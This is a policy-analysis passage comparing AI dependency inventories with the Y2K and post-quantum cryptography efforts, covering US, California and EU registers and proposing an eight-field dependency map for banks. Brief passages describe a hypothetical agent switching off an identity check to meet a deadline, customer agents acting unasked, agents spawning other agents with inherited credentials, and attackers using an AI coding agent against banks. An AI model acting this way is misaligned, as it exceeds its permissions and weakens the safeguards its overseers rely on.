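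The Justice Department acknowledged that its 2025 inventory of 315 entries was incomplete because legal restrictions prevented it from sharing some information, according to FEDagent's *DOJ Expands AI Use for Law Enforcement*. The gap may exist only in the public version, since OMB lets agencies withhold some uses from the public, though not to hide inefficiency or avoid embarrassment.

The list also goes out of date quickly. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025) found that reported AI uses at 11 agencies nearly doubled, from 571 in 2023 to 1,110 in 2024. OMB encourages agencies to update their public lists during the year but generally requires only an annual update.

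### Risk assessments that could not rank risks

The federal inventory covers only the government's own AI. In October 2023, President Biden's executive order on AI required the agencies responsible for critical infrastructure, such as power, water and food, to assess the risks of AI in their sectors within 90 days and every year after that. Nine agencies submitted 17 assessments. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (2024) checked them for six activities that a sound assessment needs.

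| Activity | Assessments that fully did it |
|---|---|
| Identified uses of AI in the sector | 17 |
| Identified ways to reduce the risks | 16 |
| Documented the method | 15 |
| Identified the risks, including how likely each was | 0 |
| Measured the level of each risk | 0 |
| Matched the remedies to the risks | 0 |

The agencies did well at listing AI uses but poorly at the work needed to identify which ones mattered. Most described threats and possible harm, but only one assessment estimated how likely any harm was. Suppose one AI failure would cost $10 million and another $1 million. The $10 million failure ranks first by harm alone. But if it happens once in 100 years and the other happens once in two years, their average yearly costs are $100,000 and $500,000, so the $1 million failure ranks first.

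The agencies said that 90 days had been too short. GAO put more weight on the guidance from the Department of Homeland Security, which had not covered all six activities, and recommended that the department correct it. In February 2026 the recommendation was still open, with completion expected in March 2027. According to GAO, the department said that a review of infrastructure policy had put the work on hold. By then President Trump had revoked the order that required the assessments. The federal AI inventory survived because an act of Congress also requires it, as is the case for the cryptographic inventory.

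### California's empty inventory

A California law from October 2023 requires the state's technology department to list every "high-risk" automated decision system that state agencies use, develop or buy. A system is high-risk if it assists or replaces human judgement in decisions with a legal or similarly significant effect, such as those on housing, jobs, credit, health care or criminal justice.

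For the first list of high-risk automated decision systems, the California Department of Technology emailed 204 agencies a form that included the definition and reminded them every week. The department reported in *High-Risk Automated Decision System* (2025) that 198 had replied and that none of them used such a system.

This was wrong, despite the 97% response rate. CalMatters' *California admits using high-risk AI* (2026) reports that the corrections department had used COMPAS, a program that scores prisoners, for at least a decade. The employment department's fraud detection system had paused benefits for 600,000 people between Christmas and New Year in 2020.

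The second list, the California Department of Technology's *High-Risk Automated Decision System Inventory* (2026), has six systems in use. Three score or classify prisoners and parolees, two monitor students' exams and essays, and one checks unemployment claims for fraud. It also includes a system in development at the cannabis regulator and a trial that the state university had abandoned.

The technology department said it found more systems because it had questioned agencies more thoroughly, CalMatters reported, but that can't be the whole explanation. The department said it interviewed the agencies that had reported a high-risk system. Those interviews could confirm or remove entries, and six agencies withdrew systems they had first reported. But the interviews couldn't have uncovered systems at agencies that answered "none". Some agencies may have answered more carefully after the criticism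 of the first list.

The law also leaves out most newer AI. CalMatters pointed to Poppy, an assistant for state employees that uses language models such as Anthropic's Claude, and to the state university's contract for ChatGPT. Neither is in the inventory, and a drafting assistant would not normally meet the law's definition. If Claude became unavailable, the inventory would not help the state find the offices that relied on Poppy.

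The entries that do exist are more useful than the federal ones for tracing dependence, partly because agencies described the alternatives to each system. CSRA, for example, predicts whether a prisoner will be arrested for a felony within three years of release. The corrections department's alternative is for staff to calculate the score by hand, which is a real fallback because the department trains some of them to do it. For COMPAS, which identifies the treatment and training a prisoner needs, the department named CSRA as the alternative. But CSRA uses only age, sex and criminal history, so it can't identify those needs.

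Readers can also piece together a chain of dependence from the descriptions. CSRA uses data from Department of Justice records, and the system that recommends penalties for parole violations uses CSRA's score. An error in the records could pass through both systems before reaching a parole agent. The department did not list these links as a separate item, so nobody could search for them across all the entries.

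### Europe's register of technology suppliers

DORA's supplier register lists all of a financial firm's contracts for technology services, so it includes AI only when the firm buys it as a service. The firm must identify each supplier with an official code, name the supplier's ultimate parent company, and say which of the firm's functions are critical. The EU's templates also cover the subcontractors behind services that support critical functions, how hard the supplier would be to replace, and whether the firm has an exit plan.

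In 2024 the EU's three financial supervisory authorities (the ESAs) ran a trial with 1,039 firms. The ESAs (2024) reported that 6.5% of the registers passed every data-quality check. There were 116 checks, according to the consultancy EY, and half of the remaining registers failed no more than five. So slightly more than half of all the registers failed five checks or fewer.

The trial registers contained more than 25,000 contracts, about 10,000 suppliers and more than 18,000 functions. Firms rated 80% of those functions critical. EY expected that share to change, because most of the registers were incomplete and firms may have entered their critical functions first. If it stays near 80%, the rating won't help a supervisor decide where to look.

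Firms began submitting real registers in 2025. The Central Bank of Ireland's *Reporting Registers of Information* describes a further review of the contents that the European Banking Authority added for 2026. The new checks include searches for dummy codes in place of the supplier's parent company and for suppliers named "not applicable". Presumably firms had been submitting such entries and the existing technical checks had missed them.

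Supervisors need to know each supplier's parent company to add up dependence on the whole group. For example, a software group might sell through three subsidiaries, to 20, 15 and 10 different banks. If every bank names the parent, a supervisor sees one group that serves 45 banks. If they all enter the dummy code instead, the supervisor sees three smaller suppliers and may examine none of them.

Failures at suppliers and other outside firms caused almost a third of the major incidents that financial firms reported under DORA, according to Regulation Tomorrow's *ESAs issue first report on DORA major ICT related incidents* (2026). Two-thirds of all major incidents caused little or no disruption to customers and transactions. Countries and sectors still report incidents differently, so both figures are rough.

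The ESAs used the registers to choose which suppliers they would oversee directly. ESMA's *The European Supervisory Authorities designate critical ICT third-party providers* (2025) announced the first list on 18 November 2025. PwC Legal lists the 19 companies, which include Amazon Web Services, Google Cloud, Microsoft and Bloomberg but not OpenAI, Anthropic or the French developer Mistral.

Financial firms may not have used those developers' models for much critical work by then. They may also have bought the models through one of the cloud companies on the list. In that case the firm's contract is with the cloud company, and the developer appears in the register only if the firm lists its subcontractors properly. Business Quarter's *European regulators consider direct AI supervision* (2026) reported that officials at a conference in Paris on 2 December 2026 indicated that direct oversight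 of specialist AI developers was likely. PYMNTS's *AI Providers Could Face Direct EU Financial Oversight* (2026) linked the change to banks' growing dependence on AI.

### Lists of models at banks

In 2011, US regulators told banks to keep an inventory of their models, such as the formulas they use to score borrowers or estimate losses. They replaced this guidance, known as SR 11-7, in 2026. The new guidance excludes generative AI and AI agents, according to *Response to Consultation*, a submission by Certavixx Technologies, which has proposed its own way of governing AI.

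Certavixx warns that the people responsible for models, cybersecurity, data and suppliers at a bank could each see only one component of an agent, leaving nobody accountable for the whole. A bank might record the formula that scores a loan applicant but not the agent that writes to the applicant, collects documents and edits the file. The bank's supplier rules might still cover that agent, but only as a purchased product.

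The Monetary Authority of Singapore proposed guidelines in November 2025 under which financial firms would keep an up-to-date inventory of their AI. British supervisors already expect banks that use their own models to set their capital to keep a model inventory. Certavixx says Britain is extending its model-risk rules through everyday supervision. The EU's AI Act provides for a database of high-risk AI systems, but the EU has postponed the Act's high-risk obligations until the end of 2027.

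### What supervisors know about AI suppliers

The Financial Stability Board, which coordinates the work of financial authorities internationally, surveyed its members in early 2025 for *Monitoring Adoption of Artificial Intelligence and Related Vulnerabilities in the Financial Sector* (2025). It received 28 replies, from 19 jurisdictions and one international organisation. A large majority of respondents collected data on AI adoption, but most reporting schemes were voluntary and many were one-off exercises. Authorities defined AI differently, and a few had no definition.

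Many authorities asked firms whether they used AI from outside suppliers, but only a few asked how important that AI was. The FSB concluded that dependence on suppliers was among the hardest risks to monitor, because data were scarce, suppliers disclosed too little and the systems kept changing. Authorities also received general reports on suppliers and incidents, but struggled to identify which cases involved AI.

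The FSB said generative AI has several layers of suppliers and that some large technology companies sell both the models and the computing that runs them. A bank could buy models from two developers as a precaution and still run both in one company's data centres. The Bank of England's AI Consortium, a group of financial leaders, found that alternatives can be scarce for both models and computing, according to Raconteur's summary of its minutes.

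Between October 2025 and January 2026, the Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance ran a larger survey of 350 financial firms, more than 140 AI vendors and 130 central banks and regulators (PYMNTS, *Global Watchdogs Struggle to Track Risks From Advanced AI in Finance*, 2026). Only 24% of the authorities collected data on AI adoption, and 43% had no plans to start within two years. The FSB's figure is much higher, probably because its members are mostly large economies, while the Cambridge survey reached 151 countries.

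In the Cambridge survey, 69% of all respondents and 76% of financial institutions relied on OpenAI. Just over half of respondents used Google's models and slightly more than a third used Anthropic's. These shares add up to more than 150%, so at least a quarter of respondents must have used more than one of the three companies. But a respondent with two suppliers could not necessarily replace one with the other. For example, a bank might use one model to draft letters and another to screen payments, and be unable to swap them.

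The 69% figure is good evidence that OpenAI has many customers, but much weaker evidence of what an outage would do. An outage would matter far more if most of those customers use its models to approve payments than if they use them to summarise documents. In 2025 the FSB thought that firms were making limited use of generative AI for critical work. Raconteur reported that, by the time of the Cambridge survey, 40% of financial firms described their adoption of AI as advanced, although "advanced" need not mean critical.

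A supplier can also limit access without a technical failure. Anthropic restricted British banks' access to its Mythos model, which experts believe can exploit software weaknesses at scale. The government's AI adviser called this a wake-up call. Banks without the model might be slower to find weaknesses that attackers could find with it.

### Agents that nobody has counted

The schemes that record systems one by one differ most in what they hold beyond the name of a system or supplier.

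| Scheme | What each entry describes | Suppliers behind the supplier | Fallback | What an agent may change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US federal inventory | A use of AI | Not recorded | A menu answer on fail-safes, for high-impact uses only | Not recorded |
| California inventory | A high-risk decision system | Not recorded | Sometimes, as an alternative | Not recorded |
| DORA register | A contract for technology services | Recorded for critical functions | Ease of replacement and exit plan | Not recorded |

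DORA's register comes closest to showing dependence, but it is organized by contract. If a bank's staff build ten agents using one AI subscription, the register still lists one contract.

Certavixx gives an example of why permissions matter. A financial firm could use a single model to draft research summaries, recommend credit decisions to a human underwriter, and make payments autonomously. A list of suppliers would show one company and a list of uses would show three similar entries, but neither would show that only one of the three uses can move money.

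In 2026 the FSB consulted on twelve "sound practices" for AI in finance, some of which cover AI agents. According to Certavixx, these include giving each agent its own identifier, listing actions it may not take, requiring two approvals for financial transactions, and having a way to shut it down. The FSB presented all twelve as options, but Certavixx wants some controls to be compulsory, because strong record-keeping can't make up for an agent with unrestricted access to customers' money. It also wants the controls to depend on what a system can do, since a firm could otherwise avoid them by calling its agent a "copilot". That is sensible, because California's first inventory showed how easily agencies can read a definition in a way that leaves out their own systems.

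There is little good evidence on how many agents institutions are failing to count. Wong (2026) argued in *Who's counting the agent army?*, a November opinion column for the financial technology press, that agents were multiplying faster than the controls on them. Kurtz and Krawiecka (2026) report in *Who Governs the Machine?* that "machine identities" outnumber human ones by more than 80 to 1 in large organisations, and that most organisations can't say what their AI systems can access.

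Machine identities are the accounts and keys that let software log in to other software. They include those used by ordinary automated jobs that have run for years without any AI, so nobody can work out the number of agents from the 80 to 1 figure. Kurtz and Krawiecka also blame the 2024 CrowdStrike outage, which they say cost $5.4 billion to $10 billion, on "a single ungoverned automated agent". A faulty update to conventional security software caused that outage, so it shows the danger of depending on one supplier but is not evidence about AI agents. Their claim about access is plausible, but they don't support it with a survey.

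An institution that checks who or what uses each of its accounts may still find agents that its AI inventory missed, because an agent needs some kind of login or key to read a database or send a payment. It may also find working keys left over from projects that ended long ago.

Counting AI agents would be difficult even for an institution that tried. Kurtz and Krawiecka describe agents that start other agents, hand them part of a task and pass on their own credentials. One approved agent could start nineteen others in an afternoon, and those could all be gone by evening. A federal agency that reports to OMB each December would have a single entry for all of them.

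## What the cases share, where they differ, and which features carry over to AI

Institutions preparing for Y2K had nearly all the conditions that make an inventory useful. Those searching for vulnerable cryptography have fewer of these conditions, and those required to map their dependence on AI would have fewer still.

| Feature | Y2K | Cryptography | Dependence on AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| A named fault | Yes | Yes for the quantum threat, not for the December 2026 warning | No |
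| A known date | Yes | No | No |
| An available fix | Yes | Yes, though some old devices can't run it | No general fix |
| Assets that stay put | Yes | Mostly | No |
| An adversary | No | Yes | Yes |
| Shared suppliers | Yes | Yes | Yes |

### Faults, dates and fixes

Programmers hunting for Y2K faults knew what to look for because the fault followed a published rule. A 1968 US federal standard specified six-digit dates (Loeb, 2026, *New Initials, Old Issues*), and in 1971 the computer scientist Robert Bemer warned in print that two-digit years called for "extreme caution". Staff can similarly search for RSA and elliptic curves by name. The December warning, which named no methods, was harder to act on.

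AI has no fault to search for like Y2K's two-digit year. Galletti (2026), in *AI agents don't have to fail in order to cause major problems*, argues that an agent can create weaknesses by taking an unexpected step toward the goal its owner gave it. Suppose a bank tells an agent to clear a backlog of address changes by Friday, and the agent turns off a second identity check because it is slowing the work. The agent clears the backlog with every address correct, and an engineer looking for a broken component finds none. But the bank could have found out beforehand that the agent's account could turn off the check. Permissions are the nearest thing AI has to the two-digit year, because staff can look for them before any harm occurs. However, a permission is not a fault, and many agents need theirs.

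In 1997 everyone knew how many months remained before Y2K, but estimates of the quantum threat to cryptography keep changing. Zhang, Miranskyy and Rjaibi (2019), in *Quantum Advantage and Y2K Bug*, reported that the estimated number of qubits needed to break a 2,048-bit RSA key had fallen from one billion in 2012 to 20 million in 2019. Daly reports that researchers at the California Institute of Technology this year put the number needed for code-breaking at 10,000 to 20,000. These figures are not strictly comparable, because machines differ in more than their qubit counts, but each is lower than the last. OMB still told agencies to remove as much of the quantum risk as feasible by the end of 2030.

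Forecasts for AI are worse. Mengesha, Collins and colleagues (2026) note in *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness* that experts' timelines differ by orders of magnitude. Anand, Seers and Reggiori Wilkes (2026) report in *Banking Watchdogs Ramp Up AI Scrutiny as Stability Fears Mount, Sources Say* that an executive at a large European bank feared major damage to banking and markets within six months. But an ordinary outage at an AI supplier could happen tomorrow, so mapping dependence on AI is partly justified without any forecast.

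Institutions may not apply a fix even when one exists. Daly reports that only about 15% of the companies working with Gartner had taken the post-quantum threat seriously, set money aside and begun to migrate. With AI, customers can take steps such as cutting an agent's permissions, which reduce their exposure to one system but don't make AI in general dependable.

### Moving systems, attackers and shared suppliers

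Old code was hard to repair. A project to move IBM's Db2 database to post-quantum cryptography, for example, ran into poor documentation and key lengths written directly into the code, according to von Nethen and colleagues. But old code stayed in place once engineers had found it, whereas an AI supplier can replace the model behind a product within weeks, and an agent may exist for only a few hours.

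Some agents come from outside the institution. *Wall Street prepares for AI's "day after"* (Mills, 2026) reports that bank customers are giving their login details to AI agents, some of which appear to have acted without being asked. Banks said they had seen no rogue agents and no hack affecting customers' money, and JPMorgan has taken steps to block agents. Even a complete list of the AI products a bank has bought would miss these agents, because they look like customers to its systems.

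Nobody was trying to make the Y2K problem worse. *Y2K: Successful Practice for AI Alignment* points out that if a bank sent its consultants home, no new version of the fault would appear to undo their work. But people who steal encrypted data or attack banks respond to defences. Anand and colleagues cite the security company CrowdStrike's statement that someone in China had probably used a Chinese-made AI agent and Anthropic's Claude Code to hack South Korean banks. A map of dependence on AI therefore has to help defend against people who may want to read it.

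Shared suppliers are the one feature common to all three cases. They let one repair or one examination serve thousands of institutions, but they also spread mistakes. *Y2K 2.0* (Dash, 2026) describes how programmers came to rely on shared code, assuming somebody else had checked it, and argues that attackers are now examining the same code with AI. AI suppliers have more power than suppliers did in Y2K, because a vendor in 1998 usually had to send out an update for customers to install, while an AI developer can change a hosted model for all its customers at once.

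### What earlier comparisons are worth

Zhang and colleagues thought that the quantum threat resembled Y2K in the ways that mattered for planning. In both cases engineers knew the cause, and the fix was simple in principle but hard to carry out. They listed three differences. Y2K threatened the accuracy and availability of data, while a quantum computer would threaten its secrecy and the means of proving who sent it. The two problems also needed different repairs, and only Y2K had a known date. The first difference matters because an institution would notice a payroll system that stopped but might never notice that someone had read its files, and AI can fail in either way.

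They also borrowed a rule from Y2K for deciding what to fix first: systems that lives depend on, then those the organisation can't operate without, then those whose failure would only be irritating. This rule works unchanged for AI because it ranks systems by what they do rather than by what is wrong with them. Their seven-step plan transfers less well, because its second step is to examine products to find the fault.

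Dash compared the flood of software flaws that AI has helped people find to Y2K, but complained that this time "we don't know what date the new millennium starts", or which systems have the fault. That description fits AI dependence as well. Loeb instead emphasizes that Y2K revealed how many unseen computers ordinary life relied on, and argues that people who refuse to use AI may come to depend on it in the same way, through banks, telephone networks and energy companies. This is a good reason to start a map of AI dependence from functions such as payments, though Loeb does not discuss whether governments should require such maps.

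*Y2K: Successful Practice for AI Alignment* suggests that the decisive advantage in Y2K was that people could set a clock forward and see what would break. If that is right, the analogy with AI is weakest on the most important point, because setting a clock forward can't show how next year's model will behave.

A comparison can be useful even if it has weak points. Hatz (2025), in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, reviewed 43 works that drew lessons for AI from nuclear technology. Hatz found that the comparison could supply concepts, widen the range of policies people were willing to discuss, and warn against policies that would fail, although critics often object that the two technologies are too different. Learning that a successful policy won't transfer is also useful. But a historical case has no counterfactual, and one case is a small sample. Y2K happened only once, nobody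 knows how it would have gone without compulsion, and the cryptographic migration is unfinished. It is safer to ask why each tool worked and whether that reason still holds than to copy the whole Y2K programme because there was little disruption in January 2000.

### Which tools of compulsion would work

**Staged deadlines** need changing to carry over to AI. Y2K supervisors counted back from the New Year, and a late bank faced consequences, including from private bodies. Visa prepared to fine banks up to £10,000 a month until their systems could cope with the date change. The post-quantum programme shows that an authority can set a deadline without knowing when the threat will arrive, but also that such deadlines are easier to miss or revise. An authority could reasonably pick any date for a first map of dependence on AI.

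After that, events would make better deadlines than dates. Mengesha and colleagues describe "if-then commitments", in which an AI developer agrees in advance on what it will do if a model reaches a dangerous level of capability. But people may disagree about whether a model has reached that level. A supervisor could avoid much of that argument by choosing a trigger that an examiner can check. For example, a bank might have to record an agent and test its fallback before letting it move money.

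**Naming a responsible person** carries over to AI almost unchanged and costs little. Von Nethen and colleagues cite a European standards body's recommendation that organisations appoint a migration manager, and OMB required federal agencies to name one. That alone achieved little, since GAO later found that no large agency had met all its requirements. The person responsible for a map of AI dependence would also need authority over the separate departments that manage models, suppliers and logins.

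**Graded examination by outsiders** carries over, but Y2K examiners could judge how close a bank was to finishing, and an AI map is never finished. Examiners could test the map's accuracy instead. Suppose an examiner picks 50 software accounts that can change customer records and finds that AI agents use 20 of them. If the bank's map includes only 15 of those 20, it is probably missing about a quarter of such agents. The sample is small, but it gives better evidence than a questionnaire, as California's empty first inventory showed.

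Examiners also need to agree on what they are counting. Alexander and Xiao (2026) warn in *An agentic bank?* that banks' claims about AI adoption deserve scepticism because the term has no clear definition. Anand and colleagues report that US regulators are already asking banks whether they can control increasingly autonomous systems. But according to Pape (2026), in *AGs warn Congress that AI threatens the financial system*, federal banking agencies have spent the year excluding agentic AI from their guidance, while state attorneys general want Congress to move in the opposite direction. Examiners can ask questions without guidance, but it is harder for them to give a bank a poor grade.

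**Direct examination of suppliers** carries over to AI if the law allows it. NCUA at first needed vendors' permission to examine them, and where a supervisor lacks the power, customers have to question suppliers themselves. In November 2026 the NSA published a list of post-quantum questions for organisations to ask their vendors. The list helps buyers who don't know what to ask, but it doesn't oblige vendors to answer.

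Examiners would need to look at different things for AI, though. In 1998 a vendor could show that one version of its software handled the year 2000, and that stayed true until the vendor changed the software. A finding that an AI model behaves well may not hold after the next release. Examiners would learn more of lasting value from how a developer tests its changes, how much notice it gives before withdrawing a model, and whose data centres it uses.

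**Legal protection for sharing** needs to be narrower than it was in Y2K. The 1998 Act encouraged companies to talk about their faults, and there was no attacker who could exploit what they disclosed. Firms that report AI incidents also have reason to fear lawsuits and need similar protection, but it should cover reports to a supervisor or a closed group more generously than public statements. The group can also be too small, as with the December warning, when most institutions had to guess which methods were weak. It would also help to settle in advance what firms should report, and one of the works Hatz reviewed recommends that AI developers decide beforehand which events count as incidents.

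Industry-wide tests carry over to AI for outages but largely fail for bad behaviour. The securities industry's Y2K test worked because a date fault produced the same wrong answer every time, whereas an AI's bad behaviour may not repeat so reliably. To test for outages, financial firms could all disconnect from one AI developer for a weekend and see which functions stop, which backups work, and whether too many firms switch to the same backup. This is the closest equivalent to setting clocks forward to test for Y2K faults.

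An agent's mistakes may be rare and may not repeat. If an agent does something harmful once in every 10,000 tasks, a test of 1,000 tasks will miss it about nine times in ten (0.9999^1,000 ≈ 0.90). Over a million real tasks, the same agent would do harm about 100 times. Testing still catches common errors, but a clean result is much weaker evidence than it was in 1999.

**Contingency plans** carry over best, because they can work whatever the cause of a failure. European supervisors are pressing banks to improve their recovery plans, according to Anand and colleagues, and Mills reports that large US banks are planning how to protect accounts, reassure customers and keep operating after a major attack. Such plans take preparation. In a pilot by Mengesha and colleagues, most of the government capabilities assessed would not have been usable in time without it. The pilot rated only 13 of 65 capabilities,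 each at most twice, so its findings are only illustrative.

Unlike a Y2K plan, an AI plan must cover how to stop a system that still appears to work. Staff need to know who can withdraw an agent's access and how to undo what it has done. They also need to rehearse the plan regularly, because Y2K plans went out of date once the deadline had passed.

### Objections to compulsory mapping

The objection that lists become paperwork is the easiest to support. Federal agencies listed uses of AI in critical infrastructure without working out which risks mattered, and European firms marked most of the functions in their trial registers as critical. Officials can easily ask for another form, and an institution can complete one without changing anything. The best counterexample is the SEC, which used its Y2K forms to choose which transfer agents to examine. A supervisor should be able to name the decision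 that each answer will affect and drop the questions that affect none. If it has no staff to check the answers, the objection is probably right and the map isn't worth demanding.

AI maps would also go stale quickly. Suppose a supplier replaces its model every eight weeks and an institution updates its map once a year. An entry that names the exact model is correct for only the first eight weeks. An entry that gives the function, the supplier and the permissions might last all year, because those usually change only when someone at the institution changes them. The institution could also require a map update before giving an agent a login. A map could not keep up with every agent that runs for an hour, so it would have to record the system that starts them and the broadest permissions they can have.

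Small institutions would find this work harder. The banks with the worst Y2K ratings were mostly small, and Blank, in *Anthropic Mythos*, argues that better security at the largest companies will not reach county water utilities, regional hospitals and school districts. During Y2K, late starters did benefit from tools and fixes that others had paid for. Such benefits are less likely when each institution has given its agents different permissions and attackers can choose the weakest target.

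Exempting small institutions would therefore leave out some of the most exposed. It would be better to ask less of them and more of their suppliers. The SEC asked its smaller brokers only for the tick-box part of its Y2K form. A water utility could list its few essential functions and the companies they depend on, and a supervisor could question those companies. Even a short form can be a burden, as it was for the small firms that the SEC fined, so the utility should also have someone to call for help.

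The objection about attackers is more serious for AI than it was for Y2K. A central file showing which agents can move money, and through which accounts, would be worth stealing. Federal agencies handled a similar problem with cryptography by sending identifiers that did not reveal what a system did. For AI, an institution could keep the details of accounts and permissions itself and send the supervisor only its critical functions, their suppliers and the results of its fallback tests. This would reduce the danger but not remove it, because a thief could still learn from the supervisor's file which supplier to attack. But attackers can already look for weak systems without such a file, and an institution that has not mapped its own agents may know less about them than the attackers do.

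Some of this effort might do more good if it went into improving the models. Browser makers and Cloudflare protected most web traffic without waiting for banks to finish their inventories. Similarly, a developer that made its agents less likely to exceed their instructions would help all its customers at once. The developer is clearly the best place to start for bad behaviour that appears in every copy of a model. But it can't decide which permissions a hospital grants or keep the hospital's staff trained to work without the model, and even the safest model can't help a pensions office during an outage.

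*The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies* (Mengesha, 2026) argues that AI developers' safety policies concentrate on preventing harm and neglect how institutions would respond together if prevention failed, because the benefits of preparing are spread widely while the costs fall on a few. This uneven split is the best argument for making maps of dependence on AI compulsory. Suppose a map costs a bank $200,000 and saves it $150,000 in expected losses. It also saves other banks $300,000, because a supervisor can now see that they all rely on the same supplier. The bank would lose $50,000 by drawing the map voluntarily, although the banks together would gain $250,000. These numbers are invented, and nobody has measured the real ones. If the map saved other banks less than $50,000, it would cost more than it was worth.

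## What an AI dependency map would record, with a worked example

Financial firms in Britain already have to do something close to mapping their dependence on AI. They must identify their important services, decide how much disruption each one can tolerate, and map the resources it depends on. *The AI Resilience Gap* (Shelby, 2026) argues that this duty covers AI systems but that many firms leave them out. Shelby's explanation is that the teams that check whether AI is fair and accurate rarely share records with the teams that plan for breakdowns, so a firm can approve a system as trustworthy without working out what would happen if it stopped. Shelby doesn't count the firms that do this, but the explanation is plausible.

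Shelby's proposal is the closest published match to an AI dependency map. Under it, a firm lists the AI behind each of its services and sorts the list by importance and by how hard each system is to replace. The firm then rehearses its fallbacks and adds up how much it depends on each provider. The proposal does not record what an AI agent can change, so that part of the map below comes from work on agent security.

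### The eight fields

The last column of this table shows how a fictional bank might fill in its entry for an AI agent that writes and releases software. Companies P and R are also fictional.

| Field | What it records | Sample entry |
|---|---|---|
| Function and importance | The work that has to continue, rated from 1 to 5 | Software deployment, 5 |
| AI system | The product or agent that does some of the work | Coding agent |
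| Model provider | The company whose model it runs on | P |
| Indirect suppliers | Companies behind the product or the provider | R, whose data centres run P's models |
| Tested fallback | Another way to do the work, with the date and result of the last rehearsal | None. Staff could release software by hand but have never rehearsed it |
| Agent permissions | What the system can change without a person's approval | The software for deployment, payment screening and regulatory reporting |
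| Owner | The person who can restrict or stop the system | Head of software engineering |
| Date checked | When someone last confirmed the entry | 2 November 2026 |

Starting from functions helps staff find AI that the firm didn't knowingly buy. Shelby notes that AI often enters a firm inside a vendor's product, or when a team adds it to its own workflow, and is never recorded. The Financial Stability Board warned in June 2026 about "shadow AI", tools that employees use without permission. Someone who goes through each step of screening a payment is more likely to find these systems than someone who searches the bank's AI contracts.

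Some large banks already record several of the fields. *The FSB's Sound Practices for Responsible AI Adoption* (Freas, Werry and Simon, 2026) describes central inventories that list each AI use's purpose, scope, risk rating and responsible staff, and help banks see which models depend on one another. These examples come from case studies in the FSB's draft of its twelve practices. The FSB published the final version in October, according to a notice from the Bank of Japan (2026).

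The field for indirect suppliers is the hardest to complete. Cen, Gailmard and colleagues (2026), in *Mapping the AI Supply Chain*, tried to trace such suppliers from public documents. They searched for news about 36 developers of large models, then had a language model extract the relationships that the articles described. After they dropped organisations that appeared fewer than three times, 4,520 remained. One entry records that ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, used OpenAI's models through a licence from Microsoft. Another records that IBM rents models from OpenAI when a client's application needs a larger one. A bank that buys such an application from IBM might have no contract with OpenAI.

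Cen and colleagues checked 50 of the relationships by hand and confirmed 45 in every detail. Of the other five, four had sources that could no longer be checked, and one described a completed deal as a proposal. The extraction therefore seems accurate, but coverage is uneven. The search works best close to the big developers and misses private deals. For example, a payment-screening vendor may never have announced whose model it uses. A bank can ask that vendor directly and make the answer a condition of the contract, so maps drawn by institutions would add information that outsiders can't collect.

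Even a bank that knows all its suppliers may not know how their models are related. A developer can train a new model partly on the output of an older one, and the two might then share weaknesses even if different companies sell them. *Model Maps* (2026) proposes a standard way to document this ancestry and argues that regulators should require developers to disclose it. A California law makes developers reveal whether they used synthetic data, but not exactly where it came from. Developers may also claim that the details are trade secrets, so a bank cannot trace the ancestry on its own.

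The fallback field needs strict rules because a firm can easily fill it in without preparing a fallback. Shelby distinguishes AI that a firm could replace with another supplier's, AI whose work staff or simple rules could take over, and AI with no alternative. In Shelby's view, a fallback that is written down but not staffed is no protection. If the bank has let go the people who used to do the work, or they haven't practised it for two years, the entry should be "none".

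A list of an agent's components is a poor record of its permissions. *AgentRiskBOM* (2026) points out that such a list may show that the agent includes software for browsing the web, but not whether it can send email outside the company without approval or pass a task to another agent. *Formal Analysis and Supply Chain Security for Agentic AI Skills* (2026) proposes a machine-readable list of an agent's "skills", the add-ons that let it do particular jobs. For each skill, the list gives the version, the permissions it declares, the other skills it needs and any known vulnerabilities. The list uses a format that companies' security software can already read, which would save much of the typing that made the federal cryptographic inventory so slow.

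Permissions also combine. An agent that can read customer records and send email can email those records to a stranger, even if two managers each approved one of the permissions for a good reason. Kurtz and Krawiecka make this point about long tasks, in which a series of individually authorised steps can produce a result that nobody approved. The entry should therefore describe what the whole set of permissions allows.

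The last two fields keep the others accurate. In *Agentic Explainability at Scale* (2026), nearly all practitioners agreed that companies first need a list of which agents exist, who owns them, where they run and whether they are still active. The date matters because a supplier can change the model inside a product without adequate notice, as the FSB warned in June.

### An invented bank

Suppose the bank has five functions. Two are rated 5 because it can't go a day without them, two are rated 3 because it can't go a week without them, and one is rated 2 because it can manage for longer. The ratings add up to 18.

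| Function | Importance | AI it uses | Model provider | Tested fallback |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Payment screening | 5 | A supplier's screening tool | P, inside the tool | None |
| Customer service | 2 | Chat assistant | P | Yes, a staffed call centre |
| Lending | 3 | Credit-scoring system | Q | None |
| Software deployment | 5 | Coding agent | P | None |
| Regulatory reporting | 3 | None | None | Not needed |

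The bank has contracts with P for customer service and the coding agent. A register of contracts would connect P with functions worth 2 + 5 = 7 of the 18 points, or 39%. But the supplier of the payment screening tool also uses P's model, so including payment screening raises the total to 12 points, or 67%.

The bank has rehearsed running customer service from its call centre, so an outage at P would not stop that function. Subtracting its 2 points leaves 10, or 56%. If P failed, the bank would lose payment screening and software deployment, both of which it needs within a day.

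If Q's models also run in R's data centres, an outage at R would stop lending too, even though lending appears safe because it uses Q. The bank would find this out only if it completed the indirect suppliers field for Q as carefully as for P.

Shelby works through some similar cases. In one, a firm replaces its fixed rules for monitoring payments with a machine-learning model and then scraps the rules. Shelby puts this in the most dangerous of four tiers, for important systems with no alternative, and suggests keeping a working set of the old rules. In another, a firm with a chat assistant keeps enough staff to answer customers without it. The danger is that the firm later cuts those staff to save money. If the invented bank made the same cut, its dependence on P would rise from 10 back to 12 without any change to its AI.

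These totals are good for deciding what to look at first, but not for much more. Two functions rated 5 may not matter exactly as much as five rated 2. Banks may also rate everything as critical, as many European firms did in their trial registers. If this bank rated all five functions 5, P's share after fallbacks would fall from 10 of 18 (56%) to 10 of 25 (40%), and the bank would look less dependent on P. A regulator could prevent this by giving every bank the same number of points to divide among its functions.

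The calculation also assumes that P stops completely. Shelby thinks that in the more typical AI failure, the system keeps answering on time but its answers get worse, perhaps because the provider has changed the model. Staff notice an outage at once, but they may not notice worse answers for weeks, and a fallback doesn't help until somebody decides to switch to it. For this kind of failure the relevant figure is 12, because customer service is exposed too.

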